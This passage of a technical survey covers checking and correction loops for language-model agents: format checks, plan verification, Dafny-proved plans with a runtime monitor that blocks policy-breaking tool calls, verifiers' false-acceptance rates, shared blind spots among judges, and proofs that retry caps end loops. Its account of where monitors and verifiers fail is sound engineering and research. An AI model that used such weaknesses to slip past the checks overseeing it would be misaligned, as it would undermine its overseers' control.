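|---|---|---|
| Quiz: valid JSON | 37.6% | 98.8% |
| Quiz: right answer among the choices | 34.8% | 76.6% |
| Questions: search rules obeyed | 66.2% | 88.0% |
| Questions: right final answer | 41.6% | 43.0% |
| Tweets: no hashtags | 19.8% | 67.6% |
| Tweets: overall quality | 30.5% | 30.6% |

The quiz gains are impressive, but both rows measure compliance with the rules, which included having the right answer among the choices. In the question-answering task, the rules required each search query to be under 100 characters and different from earlier ones. A query can easily meet both conditions and still find the wrong article. The 1.4-point gain in right answers is seven questions out of 500, which could well be chance. The rules for tweets may have conflicted, since fewer tweets had hashtags but the share that were faithful to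 their sources fell from 79.0% to 70.4%.

A format check can be worthless as a test of correctness. In Ray's calendar test with masking, a format check would accept all 96 right bookings and all 104 wrong ones. Its false acceptance rate, the share of wrong outputs that it accepts, would be 100%. Retries can't help here because no output fails the check. Ray therefore recommends reporting the share of outputs that are valid but wrong, which a dashboard of parsing errors leaves out.

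An output can also be correct but not in the required format. In Ray's logic problems, the small models without masking gave the right answer 36.8% of the time, but gave it in a usable form only 27.2% of the time. A retry that fixes the format is well suited to these cases.

### Checking a plan before any tool runs

A check on the final output comes too late if a tool has already sent a refund or deleted a record, so some systems check the plan first. In the design that *Prefix Executability* tests, one model call writes the plan and another goes through it with a checklist:

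1. Each tool exists, and its arguments are complete and of the right type.
2. Every value comes from the prompt, the starting state or an earlier step.
3. The plan collects any missing information before using it.
4. Each tool's preconditions hold, for example that someone has authorized a payment.
5. No step conflicts with the state that earlier steps leave behind.

If the plan fails, the verifier identifies the first faulty step and the planner revises the plan, with at most five plans in total. The list resembles the table of checks above, but here a model applies the rules and can make mistakes. Ordinary code is used only to score the agent's later tool calls.

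The checklist reduced invalid calls on 200 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a test of multi-step tool use. The share of runs in which every call was valid rose from 47% to 94% with GPT-5.4, and from 5% to 88% with the weaker Llama 4 Maverick. But the share of tasks completed successfully stayed at 94% for GPT-5.4 and rose only from 74% to 79% for Llama.

An agent can often recover after a tool rejects a call. Of the 148 tasks that Llama completed with an unchecked plan, 138 included an invalid call. Checking the plan is therefore most useful where a bad call does damage or costs money, rather than just returning an error.

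The benefit also depended on the setting. Checking brought no consistent gain on 164 customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop. In a follow-up that started every run from the same plan, a GPT-5.4 verifier raised the share of fully valid runs by 0.6 points, which could be chance, and added about 40,700 tokens and three minutes per task. *Prefix Executability* suggests that the customer's replies may make a plan outdated, though it did not test this. The method also needs hand-written descriptions of each tool's arguments and preconditions, as well as a state that the system can read, and many websites offer neither.

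### Proving that a plan obeys the rules

He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, use mathematical proof instead of a model's judgement to check plans. Their system needs two kinds of specification. A tool contract sets out what must be true before a call and what the tool guarantees afterwards. A policy is a formula about the whole sequence of calls. For instance, an airline's agent may cancel a reservation only after checking that the passenger has not yet flown on it:

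∀c: Cancel. ∃c′: NotFlown. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.reservation = c.reservation ∧ c′.result = true

Every cancellation c must come after a check c′ that returned "true" for the same reservation. In the parcel example, a policy might require the depot in any timetable request to come from a tracking result.

The planner writes its plan as a small program with tool calls and if-then branches. Dafny, a tool for proving facts about programs, then tries to prove that on every possible path through the plan, each call meets its contract, the plan never gets stuck, and no policy is broken. If a proof fails, the system reports which rule caused the problem and the planner tries again, up to eight times. If every attempt fails, the system goes ahead with the best partly proved plan. The model that carries out the plan may depart from it, so a monitor checks every call against the same rules and blocks any that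 would break one.

He and colleagues tested SOTERIA with four models on 207 tasks and found no violations. The best rival system avoided violations in at most 93% of tasks. With Claude Opus 4.6, SOTERIA completed 88.0% of airline tasks without a violation, compared with 56.0% for the best rival, and 90.4% of shop tasks, compared with 46.5%. The absence of violations follows largely from the design, since the monitor blocks whatever the test would count as a violation.

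The proofs contributed less on their own. With GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks, adding them to a basic planner reduced violations from 13 to 10 and raised success from 44% to 46%. Adding ready-made partial plans then raised success to 50%, and adding the monitor eliminated violations and raised success to 60%. He and colleagues did not test the monitor without the proofs, so we can't tell how much the proofs add when the monitor is in place.

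Even with no violations, GPT-5.4-mini failed 40% of the airline tasks. Rules can also stop useful work. On Toolathlon, a set of long office and file-handling tasks, Opus completed 30.2% without safeguards, often breaking a rule in the process, but 18.6% with SOTERIA.

A model drafts the contracts and policies, and people then compare them with the written policy clause by clause. This took a few hours for each of the three benchmarks and produced 24, 33 and 41 formulas. He et al. also corrected and added formulas while auditing their results, so the first version of a company's rules would probably have gaps too. A proof is reliable only if these specifications are correct. If a contract states that `track_parcel` returns the latest scan but the tool returns yesterday's, Dafny will accept a plan that relies on old data.

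### Having a model write the rules

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) designed *AutoPyVerifier* to save people the work of writing rules. A developer supplies a task description and a set of model outputs labelled right or wrong. A model then writes several sets of short Python functions, each of which returns true or false. The system tests the sets on the labelled outputs, shows the model examples that a set wrongly accepted or rejected, and asks for improved versions. After 20 rounds, it keeps the best set, which had between one and six functions in the tests. Another model call extracts details such as the final answer for the functions to read, so the verdict can vary even though the functions are ordinary code.

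The table gives results for checks that GPT-5.4 wrote. The F1 score combines precision, the share of a check's selected outputs that belong to the target group, and recall, the share of that group the check finds. A perfect score is 100. The first two score columns cover GPT-4.1's answers, and the last covers Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's answers to the same questions.

| Benchmark | First draft | Final version | Final version, other model's answers |
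|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (mathematics) | 38.8 | 80.1 | 74.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 47.4 | 79.6 | 78.7 |
| ComplexFuncBench (tool calls) | 30.1 | 85.1 | 49.7 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 28.5 | 42.6 | 37.1 |

Some of the low scores seem to come from checks that had no value. GPT-4.1 got 36.7% of the AIME problems right. If F1 is an average over right and wrong answers, a program that rejected every answer would score 38.8, the same as GPT-5.4's first draft. The 49.7 for tool calls also looks like the score for giving every answer the same verdict, since the first drafts of four of the five models tested got that number.

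The final versions for mathematics and programming clearly do better than this, but their scores of 80.1 and 79.6 are probably too high because the system chose these versions using the same labelled answers they were scored on. The last column gives a fairer test, although it still uses the same questions. The choice of model also mattered. Checks written by Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 81.5 on IFBench, nearly twice as much as those written by GPT-5.4.

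Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also let GPT-4.1 run the best checks on a draft before giving its final answer. Its accuracy rose from 34.7% to 51.7% on IFBench, where a failed check tends to point to something the model can fix. It rose from 36.7% to 43.3% on AIME and by less than four points on the other two benchmarks. Here too, the search had already used labelled answers from the same benchmarks, so the gains on new questions could be smaller.

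## How well can the model judge whether an output makes sense?

A frozen model can usually detect when an output plainly contradicts the evidence in its prompt. It does much worse when checking an answer takes the same knowledge as producing it, and it accepts its own mistakes more often than other models' mistakes. Repeating the check helps little because the model tends to make the same error again.

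### How to build a semantic check

The verifier's prompt must contain the output, the evidence to judge it by, and written criteria. In HEART, Jin and colleagues give the verifier the plan step, the tool's schema, and the tool result. The table applies the verifier's four criteria to the timetable request in the parcel example.

| Criterion | Question about the timetable request | A result that fails |
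|---|---|---|
| Task completion | Does the result give the next van to the customer's area? | The depot's opening hours |
| Argument consistency | Do the depot and area fit the customer's request? | Vans to LS1, when the customer lives in HG1 |
| Execution validity | Did the tool run without error and return data in the expected form? | A time-out |
| Constraint satisfaction | Did the call respect permissions, rate limits and business rules? | A timetable the shop has no permission to use |

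When a step fails, the diagnosis lists the criteria it didn't meet. The prompt instructs the verifier to write a diagnosis specific enough to act on, such as "expected int, received str", and not to guess at problems that the result doesn't show. In the parcel example, a useful diagnosis would be that the request used area LS1 instead of HG1.

HEART's verifier has to judge whether the arguments fit what the user wanted, but its inputs don't include the user's original request. If the planner had written the wrong area into the step, the arguments would match the step and the verifier would probably pass them. Adding the request to the prompt would be an easy fix. Ordinary code could also do most of the checking for execution validity.

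These criteria apply to single tool runs. For the final prediction, the parcel system needs a more specific check of whether the tool results support the date and every claim in the reason. The answer of 8 December failed both parts of this check.

The verdict doesn't have to be a written pass or fail. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) asks the model whether its answer is correct and calculates a score from the probabilities of the next token:

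score = P(True) / (P(True) + P(False))

If the model gives "True" a probability of 0.6 and "False" 0.2, the score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. The developer can then set the minimum score an output needs. But a score gives the predictor no reason for a rejection, and some APIs don't return the probabilities. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) instead had their verifiers reason in writing before answering "correct" or "incorrect", because earlier work had found this more stable than a multiple-choice verdict.

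### What HEART's check achieved

HEART, which is built on an eight-billion-parameter model, passed an average of 75.1% of tasks on ToolBench, a test that uses thousands of real APIs. Claude Sonnet 4.6, using a search over possible calls, passed 73.4%. On NESTFUL, where one call's output becomes the next call's input, HEART got the whole sequence right 44% of the time, compared with 40% for GPT-5.4. In customer-service tests, HEART used about three times as many tokens as Claude but cost about a seventh as much.

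HEART's biggest lead came on 50 everyday tasks such as booking travel. It completed 84% of them, while three commercial models each completed 20% to 24%. Much of that gap may come from HEART's tools rather than its checking. Its library includes 54 handmade tools for actions such as filling in forms and clicking buttons, while the commercial models, according to Jin and colleagues, tended to find options without acting on them.

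Changing the retry cap had a large effect:

| New plans allowed | ToolBench tasks passed | NESTFUL sequences fully right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.6% | 15% |
| 1 | 51.4% | 27% |
| 2 | 65.9% | 42% |
| 3 | 75.1% | 44% |
| 5 | 75.3% | 44% |

Removing the verifier gave exactly the same scores as allowing no new plans, because only a rejection by the verifier triggers a new plan. The experiment therefore can't separate the value of the check from the value of the extra attempts.

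Removing other parts of the system also lowered the ToolBench score, to 57.2% without the planner and 62.4% without the router, which fills in each tool's arguments. The score fell to 16.1% when Jin and colleagues removed both the tool library and the model-based wrappers that let the system call tools in plain language. Using GPT-5.4 as planner, router and verifier, while leaving the wrappers on the small model, raised first-attempt success in customer service by only one or two points. A stronger verifier may therefore not have helped much there, but we can't be sure because the paper doesn't report how often each verifier was wrong.

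### False acceptance, false rejection and J

Besides accepting invalid outputs, which the false acceptance rate (ρ0) measures, a verifier can reject valid ones. The false rejection rate, ρ1, is the share of valid outputs that it rejects. Discrimination combines the two rates:

J = 1 − ρ0 − ρ1

A perfect verifier has a J of 1. A J of zero means the verifier accepts valid and invalid outputs at the same rate, so its verdict carries no information about validity. A negative J means it accepts invalid outputs at a higher rate than valid ones.

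Suppose a predictor produces 100 outputs, of which 70 are valid, and three verifiers check them.

| | Lenient verifier | Strict verifier | Accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid outputs accepted | 66 of 70 | 51 of 70 | 70 of 70 |
| Invalid outputs accepted | 18 of 30 | 3 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Accuracy | 78% | 78% | 70% |
| False acceptance rate, ρ0 | 60% | 10% | 100% |
| False rejection rate, ρ1 | 6% | 27% | 0% |
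| J | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Valid share of accepted outputs | 79% | 94% | 70% |

The lenient and strict verifiers each make 22 mistakes, so their accuracy is the same. But 18 of the lenient verifier's mistakes are wrong answers that it accepts, while 19 of the strict verifier's are right answers that it sends back. If a shop gave customers every delivery date the verifier accepted, it would mislead about one in five customers with the lenient verifier and one in eighteen with the strict one.

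Accuracy also looks better when either correct or incorrect outputs are rare. *The Future of Facts* (2026) therefore compares a verifier with the strategy of always giving the more likely verdict. If only 10% of answers are wrong, a verifier must be more than 90% accurate to be useful by this standard.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, give a real case in which the worse judge had the higher accuracy. Two judges checked 1,000 outputs, 8.3% of which were safety violations. The first found 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the other outputs, for a J of 0.61 and an accuracy of 85%. The second found only 57% of the violations but cleared 92% of the other outputs, for a J of 0.49 and an accuracy of 90%.

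When a judge compares two systems, the gap it measures is on average J times the true gap. If one system breaks a rule 10 percentage points more often than another, a judge with a J of 0.6 will measure an average gap of 6 points. But J gives both error rates equal weight, and in a correction loop one kind of error may do far more harm than the other. It is safer to report both rates as well as J.

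### Comparing results with expectations

A verifier may do better with a narrower question than "is this right?" In *As Expected?*, Zhu, Che and colleagues (2026) had a model plan up to five actions at once and write down what it expected each one to do, for example "You move the glass cup to the oven." After each action, a verifier compared the expectation with what had happened. The next action ran only if the two matched; otherwise, the system dropped the remaining actions and made a new plan. It skipped the check for actions that only look for information, because their results are hard to predict.

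The table gives average scores out of 100 on two text games, ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, and on EB-Habitat, a simulated house that the model sees through images. The last column compares the token cost, weighted by price, with that of planning one action at a time.

| Test | One action at a time | Several actions, no check | Several actions, with check | Relative token cost with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
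| ALFWorld | 88.8 | 83.6 | 88.6 | 0.65 |
| ScienceWorld | 89.4 | 82.6 | 88.9 | 0.69 |
| EB-Habitat | 66.9 | 56.6 | 67.8 | 0.71 |

The check recovered nearly all the accuracy lost by planning several actions at once, and the system still cost about a third less than step-by-step planning. The system also outperformed a simpler design that replanned only when the game reported a failed action. It scored 3.7 points higher in one ALFWorld comparison and 5.2 points higher in one ScienceWorld comparison, though the simpler design used fewer tokens.

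To test the model verifier, two graduate students labelled 300 pairs of expectations and results from each benchmark. Zhu and colleagues counted a case as easy if the action had failed and left the scene unchanged. In the hard cases the action had succeeded, so the verifier had to judge from an image whether the right thing had changed. On EB-Habitat, the verifier agreed with the students on 202 of 232 easy cases (87%) but only 44 of 68 hard ones (65%).

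The paper's precision and recall figures fit these counts exactly if every easy case was a mismatch and every hard case a match. In that case, the verifier accepted 30 of 232 mismatches (13%) and rejected 24 of 68 matches (35%), for a J of 0.52. Its overall accuracy was 82%, only five points higher than if it had answered "mismatch" every time. The verifier may therefore have done better on easy cases partly because it tends to answer "mismatch". This tendency does limited harm here, because a false rejection only leads to another planning call.

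For the text games, Zhu and colleagues used a cheaper verifier based on an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system accepted a result if its similarity to the expectation was above 0.6. On ALFWorld, this check and a language model both agreed with the human labels every time. On ScienceWorld, both had 100% recall, and precision was 96.5% for the embedding check and 97.3% for the language model. The final game scores differed by no more than about half a point, and using the language model raised token costs by 6% on ALFWorld and 15% on ScienceWorld.

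Text games suit this method because they describe success and failure in very different words. "You move the glass cup to the oven" has little in common with "That can't be moved there, because the oven isn't open." The method would probably do badly on the parcel example, because "the van leaves on Tuesday" and "the van leaves on Wednesday" differ by only one word.

### Why a model misses its own mistakes

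A model may miss an error because it lacks the relevant knowledge, and if it lacked that knowledge when it wrote the answer, it will still lack it when checking. It may also rate text that resembles its own more highly, or accept a wrong answer because of the explanation attached to it. For example, a verifier that reads "The parcel left the Leeds depot on Monday evening" may treat this as a fact instead of looking for the depot scan that would confirm it.

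The most detailed evidence comes from medical images. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), a different team from HEART's, had six small open models answer questions about scans and other medical images from five datasets. Each model then judged its own answers in a new session. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. This false acceptance rate was higher than the false rejection rate in 27 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset. The questions are hard for small models, and false acceptance rates were 22 to 34 percentage points lower on general images.

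Each model also judged wrong answers from all six models, without being told which model had written them. After adjusting for how readily each verifier accepts answers and how convincing each model's mistakes are, the team found that the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the verifier had written it. For a verifier that accepts half of another model's wrong answers, that would mean accepting about 70% to 90% of comparable ones of its own.

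This could be a preference for familiar text or a shared gap in knowledge. To test whether seeing the answer was the problem, the team hid it and had the model solve the question again. In 79.0% of cases, the model gave the same wrong answer or one compatible with it. Preference and persuasion can't explain that, because the prompt contained no earlier answer. Most of the errors on these questions seem to come from the model misreading the image the same way twice.

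Other errors do seem to depend on whether the model is reading its own text. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) discusses a "blind spot" in which models fail to fix errors in their own output that they can fix when the same errors come from elsewhere. The blind-spot rate averaged 64.5% across fourteen open models, and adding the word "Wait" reduced it by 89.3%. Where that one word was enough, the models must already have had the knowledge to fix the error. Calling the verifier separately may have a similar effect. If so, blind-spot errors would matter less in a correction loop than errors caused by missing knowledge.

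There is less evidence that hiding the original conversation helps. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. The same model then reviewed them, with an F1 score of 27.1% in the original session and 28.6% in a new session that contained only the finished work. The difference could easily be chance.

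### Does a different model check better?

Lu and colleagues compared 37 open models on nine sets of problems, including mathematics, puzzles and factual questions. They measured "verifier gain", the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. In the example with 100 outputs, the lenient verifier's gain is 9 points and the strict one's is 24.

Gains from verification were smallest when a model checked its own answers and largest when it checked answers from another model family, such as when a Qwen model checked a Llama model's answers. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions resembled those of the model they were checking. The newer reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking themselves. One likely reason is that they already check their work while answering. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's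 outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

Part of the advantage of checking other families may come from how Lu and colleagues measured it. When a strong model checks itself, most of the answers are already right, so there is little room for gain. When it checks other families, some of the answers come from weaker models, leaving more room for gain. The medical-image study adjusted for such differences and still found that models favoured their own errors, so the effect is probably real, but the size of the gap in verifier gain is harder to interpret.

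Song's experiment used newer models and compared pairs of reviews. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7%. The mixed pair may have done better because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer, rather than because it was a different model. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors, compared with 82 for the mixed pair, a difference that could be chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

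The data also have problems, most of which Song points out. The program that matched reviews to planted errors looked for Korean keywords, but 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in the main comparison were in English, so it may have missed some of what Claude found. That comparison also used one of the better combinations of runs. Across all runs, mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors and pairs of Claude reviews found 30.0% to 42.7%. The mixed pairs still found more, but this is weak evidence that they did so because the models differ.

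### Why more votes don't remove shared errors

Majority voting works well if the verifier's errors are random. Suppose a verifier accepts each invalid output with a probability of 30%, independently each time. A majority of three votes accepts 22% of them, and a majority of nine accepts 10%. If the verifier instead always accepts the same 30% of invalid outputs and always rejects the rest, a majority vote accepts 30% regardless of the number of votes.

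Real verifiers fall between these extremes. A standard formula converts k votes into an equivalent number of independent ones, where φ is the average correlation between the errors of two votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation among nine language-model judges was 0.391, so they were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item on average.

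Repeated votes from a single model can be worth even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found correlations between such votes of 0.944 to 0.972 for Qwen3 models on one benchmark and 0.664 to 0.706 for MiniMax. By the formula above, nine votes with a correlation of 0.95 are worth 1.05 independent votes, so paying for the other eight calls adds very little.

Combining judgments from different models helps only to a limited extent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten open-weight judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and errors remained correlated across model families and prompt styles. Even a unanimous verdict from all ten is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent judges.

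A stricter rule is to reject an output if any verifier objects. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) simulated four verifiers whose blind spots were independent by design, and this rule cut the share of errors they missed from 0.76 to 0.40. Real models share blind spots, so the rule would probably help less with them. It also takes four calls per output and rejects a good output if even one verifier wrongly objects.

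### Is checking easier than producing?

The usual argument for using a model as a verifier is that checking an answer takes less work than finding it. Solving a large Sudoku may require a long search, but checking a finished one only means reading its rows, columns and boxes. Consistent with this, Lu and colleagues found larger gains from verification on Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics than on factual questions. Checking whether a city is a country's capital takes much the same knowledge as naming the capital.

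An easy checking procedure also helps only if the model carries it out correctly. In *Systematic Analysis of LLM Contributions to Planning*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked models to check three kinds of plan. On travel plans, half of them valid, GPT-4o was right 45.5% of the time and DeepSeek-V2.5 48.9%, no better than chance. On university timetables, whose only rules concerned clashes and room sizes, the models judged feasibility correctly 52% to 58% of the time. On simpler fitness plans, they were right 82% to 84% of the time. These models are two years old and current ones would probably score higher, but a short program can check a timetable for clashes without error.

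A developer can sometimes make the check easier by changing the question. *Verification Mirage* introduces MirageCheck, which uses the same frozen model in several separate calls. After the model accepts an answer, a new call solves the problem without seeing that answer. If the two answers differ, the model writes a neutral question that would decide between them. Another call responds to that question from the image, without seeing either answer, and a final call decides which answer the response supports.

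For the parcel, the two answers might be 8 and 9 December, and the deciding question would be "When does the next van leave Leeds for HG1?" Reading one line of a timetable is much easier than judging a whole prediction. But if both attempts give 8 December, the model has no disagreement to turn into a question, and the error may go uncorrected.

On the medical images, MirageCheck lowered false acceptance by an average of 14.6 percentage points compared with the best method that only hid the original answer. An earlier test of the idea withdrew 23.9% of the wrong acceptances, but also 12.1% of the right ones.

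## Why does a retry cap guarantee that the loop ends?

A retry cap ends the loop because ordinary code counts the attempts and stops calling the model when none are left. This is obvious with one counter, but most systems have several, and some go back up during a run because a new plan brings new steps and each new step brings new attempts. A short proof shows that such a loop still ends, provided that no call can hang and nothing refills the wrong counter. The cap guarantees only that the loop ends, possibly with a wrong answer, with no answer, or after charging a customer twice.

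### The loop and its counters

Suppose a system may make five plans in total, each with at most four steps, and may try each step three times. In pseudocode:

```
plans, steps, attempts = 5, 0, 0
notes = []

repeat:
    if attempts == 0:              # no plan yet, or a step has failed
        if plans == 0: return FAILED
        plans = plans - 1
        plan = planner(request, notes)
        if plan has 1 to 4 steps:
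            steps, attempts = length(plan), 3
    else:
        attempts = attempts - 1
        output = run(next step of plan)
        verdict, reason = verifier(output)
        if verdict == ACCEPT:
            steps = steps - 1
            if steps == 0: return output
            attempts = 3
        else:
            notes.add(reason)
```

The three counters that track what is left are ordinary variables outside the model. The model can affect them only through the plan it writes, whose length the code checks, or the verifier's verdict on a step. If a step fails three times, `attempts` reaches zero and the code prompts the model for a new plan on the next pass.

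### The proof

Write the counters as a triple: (plans left, steps left, attempts left). Triples have a dictionary order, like words. The first number decides which is lower, the second matters only if the first numbers are equal, and the third only if the first two are. So (3, 4, 3) is lower than (4, 1, 1). Every pass through the loop that doesn't end the run lowers the triple:

| What happens | Before | After |
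|---|---|---|
| The planner writes a four-step plan | (5, 0, 0) | (4, 4, 3) |
| The verifier rejects step 1 | (4, 4, 3) | (4, 4, 2) |
| The verifier accepts step 1 | (4, 4, 2) | (4, 3, 3) |
| The verifier rejects step 2 for the third time | (4, 3, 1) | (4, 3, 0) |
| The planner writes a new four-step plan | (4, 3, 0) | (3, 4, 3) |

A number goes up only when a number to its left goes down.

The number of plans never rises and can't go below zero, so it falls at most five times. After its last fall, the number of steps can't rise either, because only a new plan raises it, so it eventually stops changing too. From then on, every pass must lower the number of attempts, which can happen at most three times before it reaches zero, so the loop must end.

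Computer scientists call a measure like this triple a ranking function. *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination* (2026) states the general rule that a program terminates if such a measure strictly falls in dictionary order at every pass. The paper's system is also a capped correction loop. It prompts a language model to write ranking functions for C programs and sends back error messages until a function passes its checks or the budget runs out.

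*Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) uses the same kind of argument for agents that can go back and redo finished work. *λ_A* (2026), which defines a small formal language for agents, proves the simplest case, that an agent with a limit of n steps stops within n steps whether or not the model signals that it has finished. None of these proofs depends on the quality of the model, so the loop would end even if the model wrote random text.

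### What can break the guarantee

A retry cap guarantees that the loop ends only if every pass finishes. If `depot_schedule` never replies, the run hangs without using up its retries, so each call needs a time limit. *FAOPs* (2026), which defines a notation for agent workflows, requires a maximum count for every loop, including loops inside any agent the workflow calls. It also requires a limit on the time and cost of every action, and a response deadline wherever the workflow waits for a person.

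A retry cap does not limit how long a loop waits for a person. *Managing the Stochastic* (Thompson, 2025) describes a design for coding agents in which a "HumanGuard" shows an output to a person and asks for approval. The sample code sets no deadline for the typed reply, so the run could wait forever. Bhardwaj and colleagues exclude such waits from their guarantee and give a run that is waiting for approval its own status, PAUSE.

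The counters also have to survive a crash and restart, which would reset a count kept in memory. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore compute the count from a log on disk. When they removed this protection to check whether their tests would detect the change, the test run never finished.

A less obvious mistake is to count retries separately for each step and reset a step's count when it restarts. If the timetable step can send the run back to the tracking step, and the tracking step can also trigger a rerun, the two can restart each other forever without either reaching its cap. Bhardwaj and colleagues avoid this by capping retries across the whole run with a single count that never resets. In the pseudocode, the number of plans limits the run in the same way.

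Some agent projects have no retry cap at all. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a program that searches agents' source code for loops that could call a model or tool without limit. It flagged 74 loops in 6,549 open-source agent projects. The team confirmed 68 of them by hand, in 47 projects, and seventeen were retry loops. The code in one project, LiteRAG, asks a model for a plan until the reply parses, ignoring parsing errors and never counting the tries. An assistant published by NVIDIA responds to an empty reply by adding "Respond with a real output." to the prompt and calling the model again, also without a limit.

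Those 47 projects are under 1% of the total, but the true number may be higher because the program can miss cases. The team found them by reading code, so we don't know how often these loops have failed to stop in practice. Popular frameworks offer caps, such as `max_iterations` in LangChain and `max_turns` in OpenAI's Agents SDK, but Hou and colleagues found that developers leave them out, switch them off or put them in the wrong place. For example, a limit of ten turns on an inner agent doesn't help if an outer loop can start that agent any number of times. A loop whose only exit is "when the model says it is done" also has no cap.

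### Counting the worst case

The most work the example system can do is

4 steps × 3 attempts × 5 plans = 60 step executions.

The system runs 60 steps only if the first three steps of every plan pass on their third attempt and the fourth step fails three times. In the last plan, the fourth step may instead pass on its third attempt. In the best case, every step of the first plan passes on its first attempt, and the system runs four steps.

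If each step calls a model and the verifier is also a model, the worst case is 125 model calls, with 5 to plan, 60 to run steps and 60 to check them. The best case is 9. If each step starts an inner agent with a limit of ten turns, the 60 executions can mean 600 model calls. Many programs also automatically resend requests that the model's provider refuses because of heavy traffic. With five such repeats per call, the 125 calls could become 750 requests. A developer should therefore count the retries at every level before choosing a cap for any of them.

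Bhardwaj and colleagues give the general formula. If step v may have m(v) attempts, and the system may go back and start again R times, then

most attempts = (R + 1) × Σ m(v).

Here R is 4, since the first plan is not a restart, and the sum is 12, which again gives 60. They point out that whoever pays for the loop needs to know the maximum number of steps before the run starts, so proving that it will end is not enough. The proof above would still work if plans could have any finite length, but no one could then say in advance how many steps the system might run.

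*From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* calculates the maximum time by multiplying each step's time limit by its number of attempts and adding up the results. With a limit of 30 seconds, one plan in the example takes at most 4 × 30 × 3 = 360 seconds, and five plans take at most half an hour, plus the time for planning and checking. *λ_A* calculates the maximum cost by multiplying the number of steps by the price of a call, so 20 steps at one cent each cost at most 20 cents. The price has to be that of the most expensive call, because notes from failed attempts make the prompt longer each time and the last call may cost far more than the first.

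A typical run uses far fewer attempts than the cap allows. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) considers a chain of N steps with up to R attempts each, where the run ends as soon as a step fails all R attempts. If every attempt has at least a probability h of passing, the expected number of attempts is at most N/h. With four steps, three attempts per step and an 80% chance of passing, a run takes at most 5 attempts on average, while the cap allows 12.

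The paper also shows that when the chance can be anything and change during the run, the expected number of attempts in the worst case grows in proportion to N + NR/log(N + 1), which for long chains is much less than N × R. A step that fails often uses many attempts, but it is also likely to hit the cap and end the run, so few runs get through many such steps. This saving disappears if the system responds to a failed step by making a new plan.

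### Three attempts or four?

A "retry cap of three" can mean three attempts or four, depending on whether the first one counts. In DSPy Assertions, a system for adding rules to language-model programs, Singhvi and colleagues start the retry count r at 0 and retry a failed output as long as r is less than R. The model therefore gets up to R + 1 attempts, or four when R = 3. Thompson's procedure counts the failures before each attempt and stops if there have been R, so the model gets up to three attempts when R = 3.

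Allowing one more attempt per step and one more plan has a multiplicative effect. If the example's limits meant three retries after the first attempt at each step and five new plans after the first plan, the worst case would be 4 × 4 × 6 = 96 step executions instead of 60.

Thompson's experiments don't seem to follow the printed procedure. With R = 3, the procedure can't record more than three failures for one output, but the tables give an average of 3.94 "retries" for one model that never succeeded. In a two-step task, models that always failed averaged 5.0 attempts, which fits one attempt at the first step and four at the second. The runs probably allowed R + 1 attempts per step. Reporting the total number of attempts, including the first, is the safest way to avoid this confusion.

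As written in the paper, Singhvi and colleagues' rules have another problem. They reset the retry count to zero whenever an output passes a check. If an output has to pass two checks, and each new attempt passes the first and fails the second, a single shared count would alternate between 0 and 1 forever. The paper describes these rules as simplified and says that the limit applies to each check, so the real program presumably keeps a separate count for each, and that loop does end.

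### What to do at the cap

When the attempts run out, the system still has to return something. The main options are:

| At the cap, the system | For the parcel | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Stops with an error | The shop's program halts | One failed check blocks everything after it |
| Logs a warning and continues | The rejected date goes into the customer's email | Later steps rely on a bad output |
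| Returns the last attempt | The customer gets the third date | An earlier attempt may have been better |
| Returns the best attempt | The customer gets the date that passed most checks | The score may favour the wrong attempt |
| Abstains | The customer reads that no reliable date is available | Fewer customers get an answer |
| Hands over to a person | A member of staff looks at the tracking record | It takes time, and the person may not reply |

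DSPy Assertions lets the developer choose, for each rule, what happens when an output still breaks the rule at the retry cap. `Assert` halts the program with an error, while `Suggest` logs a warning and moves on to the next part of the program. The programs that Singhvi and colleagues tested used `Suggest`, so outputs that still broke a rule at the cap stayed in the results.

`Assert` suits rules whose violation would break the next program or do damage, while `Suggest` suits style rules. The choice is harder for a semantic check that often rejects valid outputs. Halting would throw away good answers, but continuing silently would make the check pointless. Profile-Then-Reason writes the answer anyway and passes on the warnings, which seems a sensible compromise if somebody reads them.

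A handover works better if the system reserves time for it. Bhardwaj and colleagues set aside part of the time budget for writing a handover note, so that a run that reaches its limit leaves a usable record. This time comes out of the total budget, so the worst-case running time stays the same.

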